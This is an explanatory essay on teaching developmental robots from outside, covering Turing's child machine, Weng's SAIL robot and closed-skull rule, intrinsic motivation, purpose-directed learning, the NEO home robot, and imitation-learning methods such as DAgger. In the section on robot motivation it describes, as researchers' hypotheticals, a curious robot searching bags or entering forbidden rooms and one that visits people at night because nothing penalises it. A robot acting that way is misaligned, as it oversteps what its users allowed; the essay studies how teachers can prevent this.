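# Teaching a developmental robot from outside: what a human teacher can influence, inspect and verify

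## What a developmental robot is, and why its teacher works from outside

A developmental robot learns its skills from its own experience after it is switched on, using a learning program not written for any particular task. Developmental robotics, the field that builds these robots, is modelled on how infants learn. It took shape in the late 1990s, when Juyang Weng's group at Michigan State University built the robot SAIL and another group independently built Darwin V. People teach a developmental robot by showing, guiding, praising and talking to it, not by programming its skills, and in the usual setting they never see what it has stored. The teacher is therefore responsible for behaviour whose causes she cannot examine, and the practical question is how much she can influence, inspect and verify from outside.

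### Turing's learning machine

Turing (1950) proposed teaching a machine like a child almost half a century before the first developmental robots. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he asked how anyone could program a computer to pass for a human in typed conversation. He doubted that this needed more than about 10⁹ binary digits of storage, and he estimated that he could write about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people would have to work steadily for fifty years and throw nothing away. He suggested instead writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He did not expect the first attempt to succeed, so an experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another.

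Turing also saw that, as a result, the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict the pupil's behaviour. He thought this would apply most strongly late in the education of a machine with a well-tried initial program. In ordinary computing the programmer wants a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment, an aim the teacher of a learning machine has to give up.

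A teacher's partial ability to predict a pupil's behavior cannot come from watching alone. Earlier in the same paper, Turing describes a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, which answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the reply to an untried number. A pupil is easier to predict than that program, because the teacher chose the lessons and may have seen other machines of the same design go through similar ones. Turing added that learned processes never make a result completely certain, since if they did, nobody could unlearn them.

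### Two equations

*Autonomous Mental Development* (Weng, 2003) explicitly adopts Turing's idea of the child machine, quoting his hope that the child brain contains little enough mechanism for people to program something like it. Two years earlier, in the *Science* paper *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals*, Weng, McClelland and colleagues had defined the process they wanted machines to share with animals. In this process, an embodied system develops mental capabilities over time by interacting with its environment in real time, using its own sensors and effectors (the devices it acts with, such as wheels, arms and grippers). The process is controlled by a developmental program, which is in the genome of an animal and, for a robot, is the fixed learning program that the designer writes before the robot starts to learn.

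Weng and Zhang, in *Developmental Robots*, set this against what they call manual development, which they write as

A = H(Ec, T)

Here A is the finished agent and H is the human designer, treated as a function. T is the task, and Ec stands for the "ecological conditions", the rough circumstances in which the machine will operate, such as on land or under water. The designer receives the task, works out what it involves, chooses a way to represent it and writes a program. Weng and Hwang, in *From Neural Networks to the Brain*, give the example of a robot that has to find its way around a city. The programmer decides that the concept of location matters and sets aside a group of nodes, one for each location. The machine may still learn afterwards, as sensory data adjust its parameters, but only within a scheme that the programmer made for that one task.

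Autonomous development has the equation

A(0) = H(Ec)

where A(0) is the robot at the moment of switching on, which Weng calls its birth. T has gone. The designer knows enough about the surroundings to build a suitable body, and writes the program without knowing what anyone will teach the robot. The tasks come later, from teachers. In the city example the program contains no data structure for location. It forms clusters out of sensory input, and none of the clusters stands for location alone.

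*Task Muddiness, Intelligence Metrics, and the Necessity of Autonomous Mental Development* (Weng, 2008) concludes that the developmental machine must understand the task instead of the engineer. A teacher therefore cannot ask the designer how the robot represents her task, because the designer did not know about that task.

### The teacher's way in

A hypothetical household robot comes with a developmental program but no skill at clearing tables. Its owner wants to teach it to clear cups from the table and leave a medicine box where it is.

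Weng and Zhang describe the traffic between a robot and its surroundings as the robot's context, a pair of vectors at each time t:

g(t) = (x(t), a(t))

The sensory vector x(t) contains every signal from the sensors at time t: camera pixels, sound, touch and force. The action vector a(t) contains every signal sent to the effectors at that time. The robot's history from switching on at t₁ to a later time t₂ is the sequence of pairs g(t) = (x(t), a(t)) over that period, written {g(t) | t₁ ≤ t ≤ t₂}. Weng and Zhang treat this history as one realisation of a random process, or one of the many histories the robot might have had.

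In this description, the owner is only part of the environment. When she sets down a cup, speaks or presses a button, she changes x(t). When she takes hold of a compliant arm, one that yields to force, and guides it to the cup, she also changes a(t). She has no access to anything else in the formula. Anything she wants the robot to learn about the medicine box has to reach it as a stretch of g, and the developmental program determines what the robot retains from it. Two robots with the same A(0) but different histories may treat the same box differently, and she controls only part of her own robot's history.

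Weng's robots also have internal sensors and effectors, such as one that selects which part of the camera image to process. His model includes their signals in x(t) and a(t), but the owner cannot reach these internal parts by hand. Weng and Zhang accept that a teacher cannot guide attention directly from outside, although she may shape it through reward or spoken instruction. For example, she can turn the camera towards the medicine box but cannot directly choose which part of the image the robot processes.

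She is trying to change the robot's policy, the learned or programmed rule by which it picks an action from what it senses and remembers. A demonstration is an example of the behaviour she wants, which she can give by moving the robot, operating it remotely or clearing the table herself in front of it. A correction changes what the robot is doing while it acts, as when she catches the gripper on its way to the medicine box. Evaluative feedback, such as a button press or praise, signals approval or disapproval without showing the right action. If she presses a "bad" button as the gripper closes on the box, the signal alone does not indicate whether the problem was the object, the speed or the grip.

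### Why Weng closed the skull

Weng deliberately confined the teacher to the robot's sensors and effectors. After the start, nobody reads or edits the robot's internal representation, which is whatever it stores and computes between sensing and acting, such as learned features, memories and network weights. Michigan State University's *The Developmental Approach to Natural and Artificial Intelligence* lists this condition, called a closed skull, as one of the two hallmarks of autonomous mental development, along with the absence of a specific task. According to the page, a teacher may not take parts out of the "brain", give them roles, train them separately, put them back and link them by hand. The condition still applies in *Conscious Intelligence Requires Lifelong Autonomous Programming For General Purposes* (2020), where the network has no human in the "skull".

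A tutorial by Weng (2004) in *Autonomous Mental Development* sorts machine learning into eight types by three yes-or-no properties: whether a human can impose the internal state once the task is known, whether the teaching uses a sensor for reward or punishment, and whether the teacher imposes the action. Closing the skull rules out the four types in which a human can impose the state. The teacher can still use the other four, which combine reward or no reward with guided or free action.

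Weng's main reason for closing the brain follows from the missing T. The 2004 tutorial makes closure part of what it means for a program not to be task-specific. If the designer may open the machine once the task is known, she can write the task in, and the second equation turns back into the first. Weng and Hwang also say the brain is closed to stop direct human access "after the task is known".

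Another reason, Weng and Hwang argue, is that a designer cannot predict everything, and a representation built by hand leaves out information that matters when the surroundings change. Their example is ceiling lights versus wall posters. They call tasks of this kind "muddy" because the input is raw, the surroundings are uncontrolled, and nobody can state the goal exactly. Clearing a family's table is muddy in all three respects.

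The last reason is to save labour. Michigan State University claims that a developmental program drastically reduces the hours of human work, because nobody has to manipulate the contents of the brain by hand. Weng and Hwang compare this with parenting, where teaching a child would be too hard for a mother if she first had to see and understand the representation inside the child's brain.

These reasons do not all support the same ban. The best of them, the argument from unknown tasks, is a reason not to write to the robot's memory. Doing so would undermine the claim that the robot acquired a skill through its own experience, but reading the memory would not. The comparison with the mother shows that teaching has to be possible without seeing inside the robot, but it does not show that seeing inside would do harm. Weng and Hwang say only that development "should not require" people to examine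 and alter the representation, which is a milder condition than the prohibition on Michigan State's page.

The argument from brittleness is weaker now that engineers routinely let networks learn their features from data, because a hand-made representation is no longer the only alternative to a closed skull. Michigan State University replies that many neural-network methods still need a human to link separately trained parts. This is a fair point about some systems, but not about a network that engineers train as a whole, from camera to motor. Teaching also takes up part of the labour saved. Turing assumed that educating a child machine would take about as much work as educating a child.

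Closure also makes a task muddier on Weng's own scale. One of the factors Weng and Hwang list is an internal environment that nobody can observe or impose a state on.

### Three ways an inside can be closed

Under Weng's method, the robot's "skull" is closed by rule, so a teacher may not directly edit what the robot has learned. The contents are still data on a computer that his laboratory controls, and Michigan State University even describes downloading a learned "brain" from a worn-out robot and loading it into a new body. A teacher who finds a bad habit has to train the robot out of it, because deleting it would undermine the claim that the robot developed by itself. The rule is voluntary, though, and a laboratory with a dangerous robot can drop it.

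The owner of the household robot, by contrast, has bought a finished product and lacks the tools or the permission to read its memory, or both. The manufacturer may have them, but it has never seen the medicine box that the owner knows, because, as Weng and colleagues point out, the programmer does not know what tasks future owners will teach. The owner has to trust what the manufacturer tells her about the robot's internals, including whether a software update has changed them. Her position can improve if the manufacturer supplies a diagnostic tool, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.

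Unreadability is harder to remove than a lack of permission, because it remains even when the owner has full access. With a complete copy of the network weights, she can compare it with a later copy and perhaps load it back to return the robot to an earlier state, but she cannot look up what the robot has learned about the medicine box, because no entry carries that label. This is expected in a developmental robot. Weng notes in the 2004 tutorial that a component of the internal representation often corresponds to no concept about the outside world. Weng and Zhang give the example of a child who recognises his father in a portrait. The father produces many different inputs and there are many acceptable answers, so the brain has no way to arrive at one unique internal item for him. A full copy of the weights therefore does not give the owner an explanation of the robot's behaviour or a safe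 way to edit it, since she could change a weight but could not predict what else would change. Tools for interpreting networks may recover some of the weights' meaning.

A single robot can be closed in all three ways, and when a lesson goes wrong, the remedy depends on which one is obstructing the teacher. If nobody can interpret the weights, permission to inspect them won't help. An owner whom the manufacturer has locked out needs access before better interpretation tools are of any use.

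### Designer, teacher and tester

Much confusion about what people can know about such a robot comes from conflating three jobs, those of designer, teacher and tester. The designer writes the developmental program, chooses the body and knows the learning mechanism, but doesn't know the tasks. Turing's experimenter, who compares child machines and alters the design between attempts, is a designer in this sense. The teacher starts work after the robot is switched on, and knows the tasks and the lessons but not the mechanism. The tester must check whether the robot does what the teacher believes it does, by trying situations the lessons did not cover and giving no help.

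One person can do more than one of these jobs, but this weakens the evidence. Weng and Zhang report a speech experiment in which a trainer taught the SAIL robot spoken commands. After 15 to 30 minutes with a particular trainer, the robot typically followed about 90% of the commands correctly. The trainer also ran the test, guiding the robot by voice through a floor of the engineering building. The result is good evidence that the robot had learned to respond to that trainer, but little evidence that it would respond to a stranger's voice.

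The household robot's owner is in the same position, because she teaches the robot and also tests it, unless she asks somebody else to do the testing. If she has stood beside the table in every lesson, she cannot tell whether the robot keeps its gripper away because of the medicine box or because she is there. She would learn more if a neighbour laid the table with an empty medicine box while she stayed out of the robot's sight and hearing.

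## What is fixed before teaching, and what the teacher can reach afterwards

By the time the owner of the household robot gives her first lesson, its designer has already made most of the decisions that determine what a lesson can do, including the design of the body. A child's eyes and limbs grow along with the brain, but Weng and Hwang point out that the designer of an artificial agent can build the body once and leave it unchanged, which makes mental development less complex. The body also limits what anyone can teach. SAIL, the Michigan State robot that learned spoken commands, had a wheeled base, an arm with six joints, a turning neck, two cameras and a wireless microphone. It could feel pressure at four points on its torso, and 28 other sensors registered touch on its arm, neck, bumper and eyes. It had no gas sensor, so no trainer could have taught it to notice a gas leak.

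The designer also builds in some reflexes, so that the robot does something before anyone has taught it. Weng and Hwang give the example of the rooting reflex, in which an infant turns its head towards a touch on the cheek, whether from a nipple or a finger. Later learning can override such reflexes. In the architecture that Weng described in 2003, a simple built-in pathway from sensing to action runs beside the learned one, and whichever pathway is at the higher level of sensory processing takes priority. This helps an owner who wants to train away a useless reflex, but it could also harm her. If the gripper opens by reflex on hard contact, for example, weeks of lessons in holding cups firmly might suppress that reflex without her noticing.

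The learning rule is fixed too. SAIL used a method called incremental hierarchical discriminant regression, which sorts sensory input into a growing tree of clusters and links the clusters to actions. It favours features of the input that are relevant to the action and disregards the rest, such as the lighting in a corridor. Nobody could alter this program once SAIL was running. Michigan State University also requires a developmental program to discard raw sensory data after using them to update what the robot has learned. An owner who later realises that she taught something wrong therefore has no recording of the lesson to delete and can only give more lessons.

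Finally, the designer decides what the robot starts out valuing. In Weng's account, the robot's latest sensation and action lead the program to one or more "primed contexts", each a prediction of a next sensation together with a next action. At a fork in a corridor there might be two of them, one for turning left and one for turning right. A value system V then selects one:

V({p₁(t), …, pₖ(t)}) = pᵢ(t)

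Here p₁(t) to pₖ(t) are the candidates at time t, and pᵢ(t) is the one that V selects. The innate version of V uses reward and novelty, and improves its estimates by Q-learning, a standard method for learning how much reward an action will eventually bring. When a teacher imposes the action, there is only one candidate, so V has nothing to select. Guiding the arm by hand therefore bypasses the robot's values, whereas pressing a button works through them.

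### The levers

Weng and Hwang expect the teacher to choose tasks according to what she needs and how well the robot is doing at the time. The table lists the ways she can influence a robot built like SAIL.

| Lever | What it changes directly | What it changes only indirectly | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the body by hand | The position of the arm or wheels, and the touch and force readings | The link between what the cameras show and that movement | Which part of the image the program ties to the movement |
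| "Good" and "bad" buttons | The reward signal at that moment | The estimated value of recent actions, and so later choices | The built-in balance between reward and novelty |
| Speech | The sound at the microphone | Actions, and possibly attention, once the robot has learned the words | The response to a word it has never learned |
| Objects and surroundings | What there is to see, touch and bump into | Which experiences the robot has, and how varied they are | Which objects the program rates as worth exploring |
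| Order and timing of lessons | The sequence of the robot's history | Which earlier skills a new lesson can build on | The rule that governs how much of an old lesson survives a new one |

The ways a teacher can influence the robot overlap. Weng notes that the surroundings can deliver reward, as when a robot meets a "sweet" or a "bitter" object, so an owner who rearranges the kitchen may change what the robot gets rewarded for. Almost everything she cares about is in the third column, such as whether the robot will leave the medicine box alone next month. She can directly change only what happens at its sensors and joints today.

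### What SAIL's trainers achieved

In the experiments that Weng and Zhang report with SAIL, the trainer used most of these ways of influencing the robot. He taught it to steer by walking it along the corridors of the engineering building. Force sensors registered his pushes, and each of the two drive wheels turned at a speed proportional to the force on its side. As he steered, the program linked the robot's movement to the camera images, updating its steering decision about ten times a second.

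After four trips along slightly different paths, the teacher began to let the robot move by itself and pushed it only where it still needed help. After about ten trips, SAIL could navigate the corridors using only its cameras and no distance sensor. The variation between trips probably mattered, because a robot that has only travelled down the middle of a corridor hasn't seen what the corridor looks like once the robot drifts to one side. Weng and Zhang describe the navigation as reliable but don't report how many errors the robot made, so the result suggests that the skill took little teaching but doesn't show how often the robot failed.

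To teach spoken commands, the trainer said a command and then pressed the sensor linked to the correct effector, so that the robot, SAIL, received the word and made the movement together. Later he let it try by itself and used the "good" and "bad" buttons. After 15 to 30 minutes, the success rate was about 90%, ranging from 80% for closing the hand to 100% for raising the arm or looking left. These differences mean little, because the trainer gave each arm and eye command only ten times and a single failure lowered the rate by ten percentage points. The result for "freeze" matters more, because it is the command an owner would most want to rely on. SAIL obeyed it 88.9% of the time, failing about once in nine attempts.

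Once SAIL had learned some words, the trainer could use them to teach other things. Instead of pushing the robot, he told it to "turn left" at the right spot in the corridor, and each command turned it by a fixed amount. Weng and Zhang found this more efficient and more precise than touch. It is also less direct, because it depends on what the robot has already learned. At the error rates above, roughly one instruction in ten would teach the robot the wrong action for the situation unless the trainer noticed and corrected it.

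SAIL also learned to join simple actions into longer ones. Weng and Zhang write the process as

C_c → C_s1 → A_s1 → C_s2 → A_s2 ⇒ C_c → A_s1 → A_s2

where C_c is a new composite command, C_s1 and C_s2 are commands that the robot already knows, and A_s1 and A_s2 are the actions that go with them. The single arrow means "followed by" and the double arrow means "develops into". The trainer says the new command and then the familiar ones, and the robot carries out each in turn. Afterwards the new command alone sets off the whole sequence. This is difficult because the familiar commands, which used to trigger the actions, are now missing. The program gets round this by passing its predictions backwards along the chain, until the new command is enough to predict the first action. In the experiment the simple movements of the gripper each drew a petal, and the composite drew a flower.

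Because chaining combines skills the robot already has, a teacher can influence what it learns through the order of lessons alone. The household robot's owner could build "clear the cups" out of reaching, gripping and carrying, but only if she had taught those first.

SAIL is evidence that people can teach a robot several skills through its sensors and effectors. But its trainers had two advantages that the owner of a finished product may lack. They belonged to the laboratory that had designed the robot, and they had a screen that showed the progress of its speech learning.

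### Actions inside the robot

A teacher cannot guide everything a developmental robot does by hand, because some of its actions are internal. The usual textbook agent senses and acts on the external world. Weng and Zhang call a robot that also has internal sensors and effectors a self-aware self-effecting (SASE) agent. It senses part of its own internal representation and acts on that representation. Weng counts the robot's body as part of the external environment, so only the "brain" is internal.

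In Weng's 2003 design, every action signal, internal or external, returns after a short delay as part of the next input. "Self-aware" is a strong name for this feedback loop. Weng argues that an agent without it cannot understand what it is doing or change the steps by which it makes decisions. That may be true, but it doesn't follow that an agent with the loop can do these things. He also accepts that the agent cannot sense much of its own representation, just as people cannot sense why a visual illusion works on them.

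SAIL's main internal action is attention, which lets some lines of sensory input through and blocks others. It can select within one sense, such as part of the camera image, and between senses, such as sight and hearing. Another internal action controls a gate that holds back an intended movement until enough signals for it have built up. A teacher who sees the robot pause therefore cannot tell whether it has no response to the situation or has one that has not yet passed the gate.

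The teacher cannot guide the robot's attention by hand, but she can influence it indirectly through reward and language. Suppose the robot reaches for the medicine box because its program attends to the white lid, and the cups are white too. She presses "bad". The signal arrives after both the internal action of attending to the colour and the external action of reaching, so the learning rule has to divide the penalty between them. Language could be more specific if the robot had learned words that steer its attention. However, the success rates that Weng and Zhang report for speech are for outward actions such as turning, gripping and moving the cameras.

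A designer has more power here than a teacher. Dav, the humanoid that followed SAIL, learned to avoid obstacles with a laser range scanner. To reduce the training needed, its designers added an attention mechanism that ignored distant objects whenever there was a nearby one. This is sensible for avoiding collisions, but a teacher who wanted Dav to react to something across the room while it stood beside a chair would have had to work against a decision she did not make and may not have known about.

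### The robot's own motivation

A lesson also has to compete with what the robot does when nobody is teaching it. Many developmental robots have intrinsic motivation, a learning signal that their own program generates without outside reward. In *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds, based on novelty (the robot senses something unlike its memories), surprise (its prediction was wrong) and competence (it is getting better at reaching a goal).

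Nguyen and Oudeyer (2018), in *Socially Guided Intrinsic Motivation for Robot Learning of Motor Skills*, tested how far occasional teaching can help a robot that sets its own goals by competence. Their program divides the possible goals into regions and gives each region an interest score:

interest = |C_old − C_new| / ζ

Here ζ is the number of recent attempts in that region that the program considers, and C_old and C_new are the summed competence scores for the earlier and later halves of those attempts. A region scores near zero when the results there are not changing, whether the robot has mastered it or is making no progress. Because the formula takes the absolute value, a region where the robot is getting worse also scores highly, so the robot goes back to skills that are declining. When a demonstration arrives, the robot copies it with small variations for a short, fixed number of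 tries and then returns to its own goals.

In the fishing task, a simulated arm with six joints had to use a rod with a flexible line to place a float at any chosen point on the water. Each movement had 25 adjustable parameters. The robot made 5,000 movements and received one demonstration every 30 movements. Nguyen and Oudeyer measured its average error on 358 target points after every 1,000 movements. The 127 human demonstrations came from one of the two researchers, who moved a real arm by hand while the simulated arm copied it.

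Combining teaching with self-chosen goals halved the error of random exploration, bringing it close to the noise in the simulated system. The combination also beat self-chosen goals alone and imitation alone, which were about equal. The teacher's contribution was clearest when Nguyen and Oudeyer made the space of possible goals 10,000 times larger, with most of it out of reach. With demonstrations, the program kept its goals to the water that the float could reach instead of scattering them over the whole space, as it did without demonstrations.

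A teacher who steps in for one movement in thirty can therefore redirect much of the robot's practice. However, the experiment directed her demonstrations to the regions the robot had explored least, which requires a running tally of its attempts that an owner would lack. Choosing good examples was not essential, since the combined program still had an advantage, though a smaller one, when the demonstrations were picked at random from another robot's memory.

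The teacher can even lose control over when to teach. In *Active choice of teachers, learning strategies and goals* (2018), the program selects the goal, the method of learning and the teacher together. A simulated arm learning to throw and place a ball has seven options. It can explore alone, copy the movements of one of three simulated teachers, or work out its own movements to reach a result that one of them achieved. The program favours the option with the most recent progress divided by a number that can represent time, energy or a teacher's reluctance to help. The experimenters set these numbers to arbitrary constants. The robot would ask an owner for demonstrations less often if they brought little progress.

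Baldassarre and colleagues are concerned about what a curious robot does when it explores on its own. In a laboratory with a few objects, the skills it learns will probably overlap with what somebody later asks it to do. A house offers far more to explore, most of it useless to the owner, and some of the exploring is unacceptable. Their examples are searching a personal bag, breaking fragile things and entering a forbidden room.

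Their remedy is to give the robot a human purpose, meaning what the designer or user wants from it. A "desire" inside the robot represents that purpose. They call the desire a need if the designer hardwires it, such as keeping the battery charged, and a mission if the robot acquires it from the user. The robot then has to work out what the mission means in a particular place, for instance these three cups in this sink. The user can add missions, but the designer has already set the needs, and the robot can take on missions only because the designer built in a way to acquire them.

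An invented scenario in the same paper shows how easily a user can leave something out of a purpose. A robot has a need for energy, a need for human smiles and no mission. Its user gives it the mission of visiting people during the day, but it still visits them at night because there is no penalty for doing so. The user then adds a small reward for recharging at night and a penalty of 10 for visiting at night. If the robot earns the full recharging reward but also visits someone that night, it now scores 1 − 10 = −9. Recharging by day still has no penalty, and the user may have to add one later. Similarly, the instruction "clear the cups" doesn't mention the household robot's access to the medicine box. The owner has to add that prohibition herself, with a penalty large enough to outweigh whatever else draws the robot to the box.

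Stating the purpose in ordinary language removes one step, because the user's purpose and the robot's mission can then have the same wording. Baldassarre and colleagues warn that the user and the robot may still connect those words to different things.

*Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre, 2025) describes a robot that takes a purpose by voice. The user says, for example, "learn to manipulate blue objects", and a language model picks the relevant items from a list of what the camera has detected. The program then starts the arm near one of them. Besides the usual reward for novelty, the robot gets one for bringing the gripper within 15 cm of the object and another for lifting the object at least 5 cm, with all three weighted equally.

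Cartoni and colleagues tested the purpose-directed robot on a simulated arm surrounded by a red, a green and a blue cube and two boxes. Its 24 goals included pushing cubes and putting them into boxes. The robot did better with the cube the user had named than two programs without a purpose did. It learned to pick that cube up and put it in a box, which the other programs did not begin to learn, but it lost some performance with the other cubes. Each result for the purpose-directed robot is an average of only three training runs, and its object detector had been trained in the same simulated scene. The experiment shows that an owner's sentence can redirect a robot's curiosity, at least where the objects are few and easy to name. The owner cannot forbid anything this way, because novelty still earns reward. A purpose about cups would draw the robot's practice away from the medicine box without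 making the box off limits.

### What the owner of a present-day robot can alter

Robots are now coming on sale, and an owner who teaches hers at home has to ask whether the lesson changes that robot at all. The humanoid NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X, is due in American homes at the end of 2026, for $20,000 or $499 a month. It will not be fully autonomous at first, and operators will steer it (Mielnik, 2026, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*).

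According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, NEO does basic chores by itself, on a schedule that the owner sets by voice or in an app. For a job it does not know, the owner can book a session with a 1X employee, who sees through the robot's cameras and steers it with a virtual-reality headset. The owner can also steer it herself with the app and a headset. This is much like SAIL's walks along the corridor, where a person took the robot through a task so that it should need less help next time. But SAIL updated its own memory during the walk, whereas each expert session with NEO is used to improve the base model on which the product runs.

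In a January 2026 press release, 1X (2026) announced a "world model" that turns a spoken or typed request into action. The model generates a video of what should happen next, and another component translates the video into movements. DonanımHaber's *Ev robotu 1X Neo, artık gerçek dünyada gördükleriyle öğrenebilecek* reports the company's explanation that a NEO in somebody's home does not acquire a new task on the spot from one video and one command. The robot gathers video linked to commands, that material goes into the world model, and the results return gradually to every robot in the fleet. The press release can give a different impression, because 1X claims there that the model works even for tasks NEO has seen no example of, and that NEO can collect its own data and "master new capabilities autonomously".

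These claims are compatible if we distinguish acting from learning. A request can lead a model to produce an action it has not tried before without changing the model. By 1X's own account, then, NEO's skills change lastingly when the company retrains its models, and the owner contributes data to that process. SAIL's trainer, by contrast, changed the robot directly. Other manufacturers may divide the work differently, and an owner can ask any of them whether correcting a robot tonight will change how that same robot behaves tomorrow without an update from the manufacturer.

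If the household robot worked like NEO, its owner could still ask it to clear the cups, take over the controls, or refuse to share her data, since SMARTmania reports that sharing is optional. She could also mark places the robot must not enter, such as a bedroom or bathroom, but then it would never clean them. None of these options works well for a medicine box that should stay on a table she wants cleared. If she shared her data, her correction would be combined with recordings from other homes, where some families may want the robot to put every box away.

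## Teaching by guiding, demonstrating and correcting

SAIL's corridor lessons followed a procedure that is still common. The teacher demonstrates a task, the program fits a policy to the demonstration, the robot acts on that policy, the teacher corrects the robot, and the program updates the policy with her corrections. The household robot's owner would begin by guiding the arm from a cup to the sink. Fitting a policy means finding a rule that reproduces her movements from what the robot sensed at each moment. Researchers call the simplest version behavioural cloning. It is supervised learning, the method by which a program learns to label photographs, with movements as the labels.

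### Why small errors compound

A robot's mistake changes what it senses afterwards, whereas a program that mislabels one photograph is no more likely to mislabel the next. If the gripper closes two centimetres too far to the left, it may tip the cup over. The cameras then show a tipped cup, which was never in the owner's demonstrations because she didn't make that mistake. The robot's next movement is little better than a guess, and it may lead to a situation even further from anything she showed.

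Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Let e be the probability that the robot picks a different action from the teacher, averaged over the situations the teacher meets in a task of T steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Plain imitation then has the guarantee

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²e

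where J(π) is the expected total cost of the robot's policy and J(π*) is the teacher's. For e = 0.01 and T = 100, the extra cost is at most 100² × 0.01 = 100. A task of 100 steps cannot cost more than 100 anyway, so the guarantee is empty. A robot that agrees with its teacher 99% of the time could still get every step wrong. Imagine a policy that always errs on the first step and would copy the teacher perfectly in all the later situations she demonstrated. Its average error is one in a hundred, but after that first step it may never see a demonstrated situation again.

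Most tasks are more forgiving than this. Ross and colleagues also quote an exact formula for an example in which a program predicts a sequence using its own previous output. Its expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1)) / 4e + 1/2

which comes to about 29 for the same e and T. One wrong output makes the following outputs wrong too, until another error happens to put the sequence right. If errors did not carry over, the expected number would be 1.

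Their remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). In its simplest form, the teacher performs the task in the first round and the program fits a policy. In every later round, the robot acts on its current policy, and the teacher supplies the action she would have taken in each situation the robot reached. The program then fits a new policy to the data from all the rounds. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the teacher's part as saying whether she agrees with the robot's action and, if not, what it should have done. The training data therefore includes the tipped cup and the movement that sets it upright.

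The guarantee for DAgger is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTe_N + O(1)

Here e_N is the error of the best single policy over all the situations collected, and the O(1) term does not grow with T. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. When the cost counts disagreements with the teacher, u is at most 1. With e_N = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is then about one extra mistake plus the O(1) term, compared with 100 for plain imitation.

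This improvement depends on whether the owner can undo the robot's mistakes. She can set a tipped cup upright in a few steps, so u is small. If the robot pushes a glass off the table, no correction will bring it back, so u may be as large as T, and the bound would again grow with T². The error e_N may also be larger than e, because one policy now has to handle a wider range of situations. The number of rounds the proof requires grows roughly with uT, and the proof guarantees only that one of the resulting policies is good, so someone still has to find out which one.

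Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games, where it outperformed earlier methods. Naming the right action is easy in a racing game, where it is a steering angle, but much harder for a six-jointed arm that the teacher isn't holding. In human-gated DAgger, a variant for such cases, the teacher watches the robot and takes over the controls when it goes wrong, and the program learns from her takeover. SAIL's trainer corrected his robot in a similar way, but SAIL's program discarded its raw sensory data, whereas DAgger keeps every recording.

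### Guiding a robot that is already trying

Fukushima and Tani (2026), in *Bidirectional Tutoring for Developmental Motor Learning in Robots*, measured how much it matters whether a robot is moving by itself while someone guides it. Their robot was Torobo, a humanoid with six joints in each arm and two in its torso. It had to reach for a red cylinder about 12 cm across, grasp it with both hands, lift it and put it down at the centre of a workspace 36 cm wide. Each attempt lasted up to 65 seconds. A tracking program reduced the cylinder's position to two numbers, so the robot did not have to interpret camera images. Another 14 numbers described where the robot's hands were and which way they pointed.

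Training had ten phases. In each phase, the tutor gave one lesson with the cylinder in a new place, and the robot's network then trained on that lesson. To limit forgetting without storing old lessons, the program mixed the new lesson with movements that the network generated from its earlier learning. Under passive guidance, the tutor moved the robot's arms through the whole task while the motors only held them up against gravity. Under active guidance, the robot made the movement it predicted, with joints that yielded to pressure, and the tutor pushed where necessary. The first lesson was passive in both conditions because the robot had not yet learned any movement to attempt.

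After each phase, the robot worked alone with the cylinder at ten test positions. An attempt succeeded only if the robot finished in time and its errors in reaching the cylinder and putting it down were both below a threshold. The looser threshold was about 6.5 cm and the stricter one about 4.4 cm. Fukushima and Tani ran the whole procedure with three sets of lesson positions, so each final percentage below represents 30 attempts.

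| Tutor | Error threshold | Success after passive guidance | Success after active guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Looser | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Human | Stricter | 10.0% | 76.7% |
| AI | Looser | 26.7% | 83.3% |
| AI | Stricter | 13.3% | 66.7% |

With the human tutor, the success rates of 90.0% and 10.0% correspond to 27 and three successes out of 30. The passively guided robot stopped improving early and then got worse. Under active guidance, the total torque the tutor applied fell over the phases (r = −0.726), which suggests the robot needed less and less help.

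The human tutor was one of the experimenters and knew which result to expect. Someone in that position may guide more carefully in one condition, or push less in later phases, without meaning to. Fukushima and Tani therefore repeated the experiment with an AI tutor, a network of the same type as the robot's, which they had trained on 555 computer-generated movements. For each component of the movement, it followed a fixed rule:

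δ = |x_robot − x_tutor| / ν

w = 1 − exp(−λδ) if δ exceeds a noise threshold, and otherwise 0

x_joint = (1 − w) · x_robot + w · x_tutor

x_robot is the movement the robot intends, x_tutor is the one the tutor predicts, and ν is the amount of variation the tutor expects at that point in the task. The tutor tolerates larger deviations from its prediction where it expects more variation. The weight w determines whose movement prevails. With the reported settings (λ = 10 and a noise threshold of 1.0), w is either 0 or more than 0.9999, so the tutor in effect either leaves a component to the robot or takes it over completely.

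Active guidance again outperformed passive guidance, as the lower half of the table shows, and the AI tutor's total intervention also fell over the phases (r = −0.781), so the effect does not depend on how one experimenter guided the robot. It may still depend on the design of the lessons. Fukushima and Tani deliberately trained the AI tutor to vary its movements, and a passive tutor that moved more uniformly might have done better. They also used only one simple task.

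They attribute this to consistency. A tutor who moves a limp robot reaches the same goals by a different path and at a different pace each time, and the network may blend these into a movement that achieves nothing. A robot that is already moving keeps each new lesson close to its earlier ones, except where the tutor intervenes. Training loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts its lessons, was lower under active guidance. That fits the explanation, although a robot will naturally be better at predicting a movement it partly made itself. Another possible reason, based on DAgger, is that the active lessons contained situations the robot had got itself into. The experiment does not separate the two explanations. Under either one, it makes sense for the household robot's owner to guide the arm fully the first time, then keep a light hand on it while the robot tries.

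### Several rules fit the same lessons

A robot can copy every demonstration correctly and still learn the wrong rule. Suppose that in every lesson the medicine box was red and stood on the left of the table, while the cups were white and stood on the right. The owner meant "leave boxes alone", but "leave red things alone" and "do not reach left" fit her lessons equally well, and repeating the same layout would not rule either out. Placing a blue box and a red cup on the right would distinguish the three rules.

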